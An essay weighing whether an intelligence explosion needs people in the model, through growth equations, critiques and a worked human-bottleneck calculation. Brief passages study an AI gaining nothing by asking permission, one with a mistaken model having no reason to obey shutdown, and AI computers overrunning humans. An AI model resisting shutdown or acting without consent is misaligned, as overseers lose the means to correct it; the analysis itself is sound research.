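A world outside the program doesn't have to contain people. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe the problem with a language model that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output. If it learns perfectly, it is the same as its predecessor, and otherwise it changes, but not necessarily for the better. It needs a test from outside itself, and Zenil and colleagues accept that experiments, measuring instruments and proof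 checkers can provide one. They consider it essential that the system can still discover its own mistakes, whether or not humans are present. A model of AI research could therefore include telescopes and laboratories and still be closed.

### Capability is not description length

The bound limits information, which is a poor guide to capability. If the sealed program can toss a coin, its information grows by about one bit per toss, but it doesn't get better at anything. A program can also get much better while gaining almost no information. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and Go and no human games. It played against itself, and within a day it could beat the strongest earlier programs. If its random choices came from a generator with a known starting number, the training code, that number and the length of the training run would be enough to reconstruct the finished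 player. The finished player's shortest description is therefore hardly longer than the beginner's, but getting from one to the other takes an enormous amount of computing.

An even more extreme example is a short program that would play chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. It would not make its first move within the age of the universe. *Semi-Countable Sets* discusses an alternative to Kolmogorov's measure, Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the computing time to the length of the program. Thirty years of computing still adds only about sixty bits. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, by contrast, scores an agent on the rewards it earns across many environments, however short its description.

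Self-play worked in chess and Go because their fully formal rules determine who has won, so a program can play both sides and score millions of games without human help. A proof checker can likewise score mathematical proofs, and a clock can score the speed of code. A sealed program could get better at any of these, though not necessarily for long. Yampolskiy describes optimisers that people apply to their own source code. The first pass might make such a program 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more, further passes bring no improvement.

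Designing a medicine, by contrast, requires experiments. A sealed program can work out the consequences of whatever it contains about the liver, but if some of that is wrong, more computing won't reveal the error. Whether a contract is fair or a novel is good depends on people's judgement, so a test that leaves people out would measure something else. AI research includes tasks of all these kinds. Timing the next system can show whether it is faster, but whether it is more useful depends partly on its users.

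### Are the problems too hard?

A computer could solve many problems in principle, but the time or memory it needs rises steeply with the size of the problem. Complexity theory classifies problems by how steep that rise is. The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth in difficulty to argue that an AI won't rapidly bootstrap itself to superintelligence. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its level, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

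The 70 per cent seems to come from a square root, since √2 is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2. By that rule, a human team at level 1 could have built only a level 1 machine, but the team in Naam's example built one at level 2. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who quotes Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that the AI could copy itself and so produce a successor 100 per cent as intelligent as itself.

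Naam's idea works better if effort accumulates. Suppose reaching capability A takes Aᵐ units of work in total, and a system of capability A works at a rate proportional to A. Growth then follows the power law of the previous section, with r = 2 − m. If difficulty rises as the square, m is 2 and r is 0, so A grows linearly without limit, and Naam is right that there is no runaway. If m is 1, growth is exponential, and if m is below 1, A reaches a finite-time singularity. Complexity theory does not supply the value of m for AI research, so someone would have to measure it.

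Branwen's essay breaks the complexity argument into steps and attacks most of them:

- The best-known hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. For 1.9 million cities, they have found a tour within 0.05 per cent of the shortest.
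- The classes ignore constant factors, so two systems in front of the same wall can differ a thousandfold in speed. An AI can also acquire more hardware, while Naam's calculation holds it fixed.
- A small advantage can be decisive. On their chess ratings, the program Komodo would take about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If each game has a winner, that means winning 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

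The first two replies are enough to refute the claim that complexity theory forbids an explosion. Go is a hard problem in the theory's sense, but programs still became far better at it than people. The third reply is about consequences, which complexity theory doesn't cover, and it depends on who the opponent is. Like Ord, Branwen doesn't take the infinity literally, so the human level comes back into the definition.

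### Prediction needs data

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) starts from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that growth is only linear if resistance also rises in proportion.

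He then asks how resistant prediction is, since a system that can't predict better can't become more intelligent in the relevant sense. He considers an ideal reasoner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, and finds four things that it could improve:

| What improves | Limit on self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | a perfect calculation |
| Speed | the hardware |
| Starting assumptions | no way to improve them without data |
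| Data | unknown |

The first three have limits that a system can't pass by rewriting its own code. Data has no such limit, but the system has to get it from outside, and Benthall concludes that nobody can estimate how hard that is "without modeling the environment". He says the argument is not decisive, and it is weakest on how far away the limits are. A perfect calculation may be the limit, but if present systems are far below it, they could still improve enormously. New hardware also raises the limit on speed. His point about data is stronger. A system that has to predict planets can use a purely physical model of its environment. But Benthall also counts hacking and manipulating people as partly matters of prediction, and a model of those has to include people.

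### From programs to history

A proof of impossibility can also fail to establish what will happen in practice. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a book that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques and do not rule out other kinds of theories.

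On the other side, Chalmers's argument comes closest to a proof about what will happen. He argues that there will be AI at the human level, then above it, then far above it. By definition, each generation in his series exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. This rules out the halving gains that Good's argument allowed, so a finite number of generations can pass any level. That step is simple induction. But the premise that each generation will build the next is about the world, and Chalmers asserts it only "absent defeaters". His defeaters include catastrophes, resource shortages, lack of interest and a decision not to create a successor. Humans would build the first such AI, so the decision could be theirs. Theorems about programs need no such exception, because they begin with a program that is already running.

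## The case that people must be part of the claim

Chalmers lists a human decision among the things that might interrupt an explosion. Other writers give people a larger role, for largely unrelated reasons. François Chollet argues that no mind can get far ahead of the civilisation around it. Marcus Hutter asks who would be able to notice an explosion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI systems can do from what people use them for. James Evans and two co-authors hold that intelligence belongs to groups. Most of these arguments show more convincingly that a model without people would forecast badly than that it would be meaningless.

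### A mind and its surroundings

Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He thought it was a mistake to picture intelligence as a brain in a jar that someone could improve without limit, whatever its situation. A human brain is adapted to a human body and upbringing, and he doubted that it would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He argued that most of a person's ability to solve problems comes from outside the brain, from language, books, computers and other people.

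Chollet expected civilisation to produce an AI more intelligent than a single human. But he thought this AI could not design one more intelligent than itself, just as no single human can, because that takes a whole civilisation. On this view, the loop of self-improvement has long been running through everyone's tools at once. Its pace is roughly linear because bottlenecks and counter-reactions offset the gains. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

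Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts such a loop, answered Chollet almost line by line in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet had cited. Under this theorem, no method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

For a coin of unknown bias, a rule named after Laplace puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, the rule does no better than guessing, as the theorem requires. But if the coin has a fixed bias, the rule's estimate approaches it as the tosses accumulate. People are more general than the rule because they can also spot patterns it misses, such as strict alternation.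 In a world that has patterns, the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that Chollet had used it to set limits on AI.

Yudkowsky's best reply to the rest of the essay is to ask why Chollet's argument doesn't also show that no primate could ever walk on the Moon, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too. He also denied that a group always gets further than an individual. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

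His argument from Go is weaker. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days by playing against itself, but a mind that needs a laboratory or a customer to test its work can't score itself this way.

Yudkowsky answered the point about linear progress by noting that world GDP has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. He broadly accepted that recent science has advanced linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single unified machine. So both men are making claims about human institutions. Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because their experiments would still take time and computing power.

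Chollet's argument is a reason to include the surroundings in any forecast, but it doesn't show that the claim is meaningless without them. He calls an explosion impossible, and a claim must mean something before it can be false. The surroundings also need not contain people. Lifeboat Foundation lists the essay under a milder title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which better suits an argument from precedent. According to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024), Chollet argued in a later podcast that large language models will never be intelligent in the usual sense but that other approaches to AI might be. This leaves open what a machine could do once it was intelligent.

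### Who would notice an explosion

Vinge defined the technological singularity by the limits of human prediction, so his definition refers to observers. The definition of an intelligence explosion doesn't obviously refer to them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, tested whether it does with a thought experiment about a society of software agents who live in a virtual world and keep improving the computers they run on. He called the agents insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders.

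Suppose first that the agents turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. For a while the outsiders can record what happens and replay it slowly, though they fall further behind. Later their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse physical properties. Better equipment might not help, because a society that wants to save memory will compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

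Now suppose the agents turn more and more matter into computers of the same quality. The outsiders then have to compete with the agents for resources, and they lose. They can't flee for long, because the computers could in theory spread at almost the speed of light.

What the insiders experience depends on how the extra computing is used. If it speeds up the agents and their virtual surroundings equally, they notice no change in their own world. In Solomonoff's series, where computing speed becomes infinite after four years, each doubling takes two years of the agents' own time. They would live through an endless series of ordinary two-year periods while the world outside seemed to slow to a halt.

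If the extra computing adds agents, no individual gets smarter. The society as a whole might get smarter, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good the outcome is. If agents speed up but their surroundings don't, the agents have more time to think about each observation. This should improve their decisions, though probably only up to a point, because thinking longer does not supply new information.

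Computing power could therefore become infinite while insiders experience normal life and outsiders see noise. Hutter concluded that it is unclear "in which sense an intelligence explosion has happened", and compared the situation to a tree falling in a forest with no one around.

One can reply that events can happen without witnesses, as continents drifted for billions of years before anyone noticed. Hutter himself wanted to settle the question with the measure of intelligence he had developed with Shane Legg, whose definition doesn't mention an observer. If that measure works, the claim has a meaning that doesn't depend on people.

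The thought experiment also shows that an explosion can harm outsiders who fail to perceive it. They could lose their planet to an expanding mass of computers without recognising intelligence at work. Other critics would not accept Hutter's starting assumptions that the agents design their own hardware and that humans matter less and less to the process.

### What machines can do and what people do with them

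In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technical progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and use spreads as organisations and laws adjust. Only the early stages can move at the speed of AI research. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their factories around them. Passing the bar exam also doesn't make an AI a lawyer, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

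Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People gained most of their power over nature through technology, with brains much like those of their ancestors, and they can use AI in the same way. An AI system's power depends partly on what people allow it to do and how closely they supervise it. We therefore can't predict from a curve of capability alone whether humans will lose control.

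This is the strongest of the four arguments if the claim includes a break in human history, as it does in Thorstad's analysis. It is weaker against the claim that capability will run away. The research loop only needs the AI company to adopt each new system, and the company can use that system to develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or courts. Slow adoption elsewhere might reduce the company's income and what it learns from customers, but how much this would slow the research is an empirical question. Some power also doesn't depend on adoption. For example, the AI systems that hacked outside computers in 2026 did not need the owners to adopt them.

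### Intelligence as a property of groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. They argue that intelligence is not one quantity that must be above or below the human level, and that even the human level is unclear, because human intelligence is already collective.

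They find several earlier intelligence explosions in history, and in each of them a new kind of group appeared while individual brains stayed much the same. Language let people build up knowledge over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved part of this shared intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to begin with eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions, and later trillions, of AI agents.

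Their evidence from AI comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that the steps written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain something like a debate among different perspectives that question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems rose. Models also became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers.

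However, a group need not contain people. The debate inside a reasoning model has no human participants, and neither does Hutter's virtual society. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next explosion to be non-biological. If reward for accuracy alone is enough to produce a useful debate, this result even supports a closed model, with many agents instead of one. Yudkowsky said in 2017 that it makes little difference to outsiders whether they face a hundred agents or one, as long as the whole behaves coherently.

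Evans and colleagues could answer that AI models carry human society within them because they learned from human writing. That is true of the models' origin, but a closed mathematical model can treat that writing as a starting condition. It would need something else if further progress depended on new human writing.

They also use "intelligence explosion" in a different sense, to mean the emergence of a new social unit of thinking. This requires no particular growth rate, so they can write that the explosion is already here. Someone who predicts that AI capability will double ever faster could accept all of this, and the prediction could still be right or wrong.

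### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues produced a world population curve that pointed to a singularity in 2026. Their curve is a useful test of these arguments.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from an idea about cooperation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the population N:

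dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.990, which makes the exponent about 2.01, almost exactly the r = 2 power law. With t as the calendar year, the population is:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The choice of day was partly showmanship, since it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). But the fit was good, with a typical error of 7 per cent over two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within thirty years.

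The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the formula seemed to work. According to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population began to fall behind it around 1993. But the growth law had failed much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, about twice the real rate. The totals still agreed only because the population had earlier run ahead of the curve.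 Anyone tracking AI capability against a hyperbola could make the same mistake by watching the level instead of the growth rate.

The fall in fertility that broke the trend had causes outside the formula. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents chose to have more of them. As fewer children died, families had fewer babies, especially once contraception spread and people moved to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

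Demographers had other objections to the formula. One, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. They were right, but in the formula each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so this limit would not have mattered until about May 2025, when the formula gives a population of 120 billion. Human choices had slowed population growth some sixty years before that.

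The variable N in the equation counts people, so the equation did not fail because it left people out. An open model, like a closed one, can omit the behaviour that matters.

Von Foerster and colleagues knew that behaviour could change. Their subtitle says that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and they ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which they calculated would have to cut the birth rate by about half. MacEachern reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although the population still grows, partly because people live longer.

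It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the forecast. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), which draws on von Foerster's archive, recounts that readers took it as anything from a dire warning to a mathematical parlour trick. He describes the article as a model of cybernetics, the science of how systems regulate themselves, with the message that people should control their numbers before the equation came true. On that reading, its authors hoped the forecast would fail.

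The failed curve also doesn't refute every causal model that produces a hyperbola. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a loop in which more people produce better technology and better technology supports more people. The loop weakened when population growth slowed. This shows that extra wealth no longer led to extra people, not that extra researchers no longer improve technology. Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without population growth.

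This reply works because it identifies the link that failed and says what could replace it. Refitting the curve would not be enough. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* gives a version with k = 1.17 and doomsday around 2100 that also fits the data reasonably well. If the singularity can move by more than seventy years with the fit still decent, the fit is poor evidence for the mechanism.

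Alexander's version needs evidence for each of its links, and at least one still involves a choice. Instead of parents deciding to have more children, someone has to decide to spend money on artificial researchers, and a government could forbid that spending. In Solomonoff's equations, that decision appears as R, the rate of spending, which he held constant.

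## The middle position: people as variables in the equations

Von Foerster's equation had a variable for the number of people, and Solomonoff's had a term for what they spend, yet both are ordinary mathematics. The middle position generalises from such cases. It holds that anyone who thinks people matter to an intelligence explosion can represent them with a variable and calculate how much difference they make, without having to choose between mathematics and people. Economists have developed this approach furthest because they already had an equation for how researchers produce ideas.

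### Researchers in an equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β are the same as in Ord's derivation, which starts from this equation. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, while β is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

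With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model can't even keep growing exponentially. If β is 2, for example, A ends up growing as the square root of time. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers does too, and A then grows at λ/β times the rate of L. With λ = 1 and β = 2, a research workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 2 per cent. According to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that this growth drove the technology.

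To apply the equation to AI, a modeller has to decide what replaces L in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) considers the case where machines do all the research. Better technology leads to more machines, so if λ is 1, dA/dt behaves like A^(2−β). A then reaches a singularity whenever β is below 1, which can happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as they do so slowly enough.

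If machines produce all the goods but technology advances only at a steady rate, economic growth speeds up without limit, but output is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call this a Type I growth explosion and call infinite output in finite time a Type II explosion. The kind of explosion therefore depends on which human jobs the machines take over.

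Aghion, Jones and Jones also considered what happens if some jobs remain. They drew on William Baumol, who explained that live music gets more expensive as factories improve because a string quartet still needs four players and the same number of minutes. They concluded that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), hold the hardware fixed and let AI systems do all the research on AI software. They define r as the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when the research effort doubles. If r is more than one, each doubling comes faster than the last. In Jones's symbols r is λ/β, so r > 1 is the condition from Ord's derivation, that λ exceeds β. This r differs from the exponent in the power law. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5,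 r is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite an estimate of 1.2 for this number, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range includes both a runaway process and one that fizzles out. They put the chance that software progress accelerates on its own at about 50 per cent. They raise it to about 75 per cent if AI also designs the chips, and to about 90 per cent if robots build the chip factories as well.

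In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the research in other sectors.

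A rougher calculation than theirs suggests how even a 5 per cent weight for AI in chip research could matter. If doubling the AI workforce produces only 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency, that is too little for a runaway. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that doubling all the research effort on chips has led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. If AI's weight in that research is 5 per cent, doubling the AI workforce adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 of a doubling. The total is then 1.05, just enough for a runaway. This assumes that extra AI labour can partly make up for a fixed number of people in the other 95 per cent, which may not be true.

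| Model | Who does the research | Condition for a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | a fixed number of people | impossible |
| Aghion and colleagues | machines that multiply with technology | β below 1, if λ is 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI on fixed hardware | λ above β |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | AI and people in several sectors | combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns |

### Ideas get harder to find

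Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that handing the research to AI would not remove the difficulty, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. He allows a partial exception, since human research slows partly because there is ever more to know, and AI systems are good at holding large stocks of knowledge.

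The reply is that β already represents this difficulty, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion include it. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research labour grows fast enough to compensate.

Thorstad's example from the chip industry shows how much depends on this comparison. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. That is close to the figure Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use to argue that an explosion is likely. They are right that a loop with a ratio of five would run away, even though research became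 much less productive, as Thorstad says.

But the ratio may not stay at five. It counts laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and it should fall as chips approach physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept both points. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Chalmers, who noted that a modest difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. That is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence about what happens after intelligence has grown a thousandfold.

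Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether this prevents a runaway depends on what rises slowly. If only our performance scores do, research can still accelerate. If an AI system's research output rises only with the logarithm of its efficiency, log A replaces L in Jones's equation, and there is no singularity for any β above 0.

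Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical constraints and bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can run faster and the last tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. He credits this point to Aghion and colleagues and applies it to algorithms and hardware. The same arithmetic holds for a step that only people can do.

### One human step in a hundred

Let h be the share of AI research that needs people, and let AI do the rest A times as fast as before. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes h for the human part and (1 − h)/A for the machine part. The speed of research is therefore:

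1/(h + (1 − h)/A)

Suppose that capability grows at a rate k when research runs at its original speed, and proportionally faster when research is faster. Then:

dA/dt = kA/(h + (1 − h)/A)

When h = 0, this is again the r = 2 power law, which reaches its singularity after ten years if k is 0.1 per year and A starts at 1.

Now let h be any fixed number above 0. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k/(h + (1 − h)/A). Since (1 − h)/A is never negative, this rate can't exceed k/h. Because its growth rate is capped, A stays below some exponential and can't become infinite in finite time.

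The exact solution shows where the singularity goes. Starting from A = 1, the time needed to reach capability A is:

t = [h ln A + (1 − h)(1 − 1/A)]/k

The machine part, (1 − h)(1 − 1/A), never exceeds 1 − h. The human part, h ln A, grows without limit as A increases, so reaching infinite capability would take infinitely long. The table uses k = 0.1 per year.

| h | Cap on growth rate, per year | Years until A = 10 | Years until A = 1,000 | Years until A = 1,000,000 |
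|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 22.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 39.5 | 74.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 69.1 | 138.2 |

If people do one hundredth of the original work, there is no singularity, but the growth rate can still approach 10 a year, enough to multiply A by about 22,000 every year. Capability passes a million after 11.3 years instead of 10, a difference that a government trying to respond would hardly notice. If people do half the work, the same rise takes 74 years. In practice, the size of h therefore matters much more than whether it is exactly zero, although a singularity occurs only if h is zero.

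A fixed h is also doubtful. If h = 0.01, the 1% of the work done by people takes as long as the 99% done by machines once A reaches 99, and at higher values of A the human work accounts for most of the delay. An AI company would then have a strong reason to reduce h by automating that work.

Suppose h, the time people spend on each unit of research, falls in proportion to 1/A from a starting value h₀. Each unit then takes at most (1 + h₀)/A, so dA/dt is at least kA²/(1 + h₀), and the singularity returns. Even if people do half the work at the start, it arrives after 12.5 years. If h falls more slowly, as 1/√A, dA/dt eventually grows as A^1.5, which still produces a singularity. If h falls only as 1/log A, dA/dt eventually grows as A log A, which gives super-exponential growth but no singularity. A legal requirement that people spend a fixed amount of time on each unit of research would keep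 h above zero and rule out a singularity.

The calculation also assumes that extra machine work can't make up for missing human work. Where a researcher with good judgement picks ten promising experiments, a machine with no judgement might run ten thousand and keep the ones that succeed. Economists often describe this kind of partial replacement with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which here makes the speed of research A^(1−h). Growth is then kA^(2−h), which has a singularity for every h below 1. With h = 0.5, the singularity arrives after twenty years, whereas the earlier formula gives none. To predict whether there will be a singularity, one therefore needs to know both h and whether machines can make up for missing human work.

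Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible result in their network model, where bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough.

### Whether interaction is more than computation

These equations include people only as a source of labour, but people also answer questions, object and change their plans. In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, claimed that the standard theory of computation leaves such exchanges out. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts and produces its answer when it stops. A program that books flights receives new input while it runs, and what a customer types next may depend on what the program has just displayed. Wegner concluded that no Turing machine can capture this behaviour, and that interactive systems have no complete formal description.

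Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen disputed this in 1998, as did Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson in 2007. They argued that interaction doesn't let computers compute more than Turing machines can. At any moment the booking program has received a finite list of inputs, and a Turing machine given the same list can compute the program's next response. If the customer's behaviour is also computable, one Turing machine can simulate both sides. If it isn't, any power beyond a Turing machine's comes from the customer.

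I think the critics are right about computing power, but interaction adds information. A sealed program's algorithmic information can grow only with the logarithm of its running time. A program that receives input can also gain up to one bit for every bit that comes in. In a game of twenty questions, the answers supply twenty bits, enough to single out one object from about a million. A sealed program could not identify the object the other player has in mind, however much computing it did.

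A description of the program doesn't determine what it will do once people can reply to it, which supports the critics of closed models. But the exchange can still be described mathematically. Wegner himself later worked with Dina Goldin and others on persistent Turing machines, a formal model of programs that keep their memory between inputs.

### A machine that learns what a person wants

Assistance games give a mathematical form to a condition like Good's, that the machine be docile enough to stay under control. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley set out the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these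 probabilities as it watches the person act.

In a follow-up, the same researchers gave the person an off switch. Suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine asks first and the person knows which case it is, the person allows the action only if it is good. Asking is then worth 6 on average, so the machine does best by leaving the decision to the person.

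The value of asking depends on how reliable the person is. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting without permission, so the machine does better by not asking. The machine also gains nothing by asking if it is already certain that the action is good. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a mistaken model of the person's goals may have no reason to obey a command to shut down.

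The off-switch theorem therefore gives exact conditions for human control, with human error as one of the variables. It is less useful for analyzing an intelligence explosion, because the game has only one machine and an explosion involves many generations of them. For its conditions to hold in every generation, each machine would also have to build a successor that plays the same game, which the theorem doesn't cover.

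### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People also react to predictions about themselves. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They let the data depend on the published model and studied what happens if its makers keep retraining it on the behaviour it causes.

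Consider an app that predicts the delay on a road. Drivers avoid the road if the app predicts a long delay, so a prediction of θ minutes leads to a delay of 30 − 0.5θ minutes. If the app predicts 22 minutes, the delay is 19. The app then uses 19 as its next prediction, and the delay is 20.5. The next delay is 19.75, and the predictions and delays both approach 20, where the prediction is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable.

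Now suppose that drivers react three times as strongly, so the delay is 50 − 1.5θ. A prediction of 20 would still be correct. But if the app first predicts 22, the delays are 17, 24.5, 13.25 and about 30, further from 20 each time.

In the general case, retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than m/s. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, s limits how fast the slope of the prediction error can change as the model or the data change, and m measures how sharply the error rises around its minimum. In the road example, m and s are both 1 if the app minimises half the squared error, so ε = 0.5 satisfies the condition and ε = 1.5 does not. Convergence makes the prediction accurate but not necessarily good for anyone. For example, a bank could correctly predict defaults that its own interest rates cause.

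A forecast of an intelligence explosion can affect whether or when one occurs, by frightening governments or attracting investors. Suppose a government will ban automated AI research if the official forecast puts an explosion before 2040, and that without the ban one would occur in 2035. A forecast of 2035 would be wrong because the ban would prevent the explosion. A forecast of no explosion would also be wrong, because there would be no ban and the explosion would occur.

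The sudden jump in the government's response, rather than the presence of people, makes the claim appear to have no consistent answer. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within a fixed range and changes continuously with the forecast. If the forecaster publishes a probability, and the government becomes gradually more likely to act as that probability rises, some probability will be correct, though finding it requires learning how governments respond.

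### Where the human numbers come from

Critics of closed models can accept all these theorems and still object that the values of λ, h, the error rate e and the sensitivity ε come from observation, that they may change, and that the theory does not determine them.

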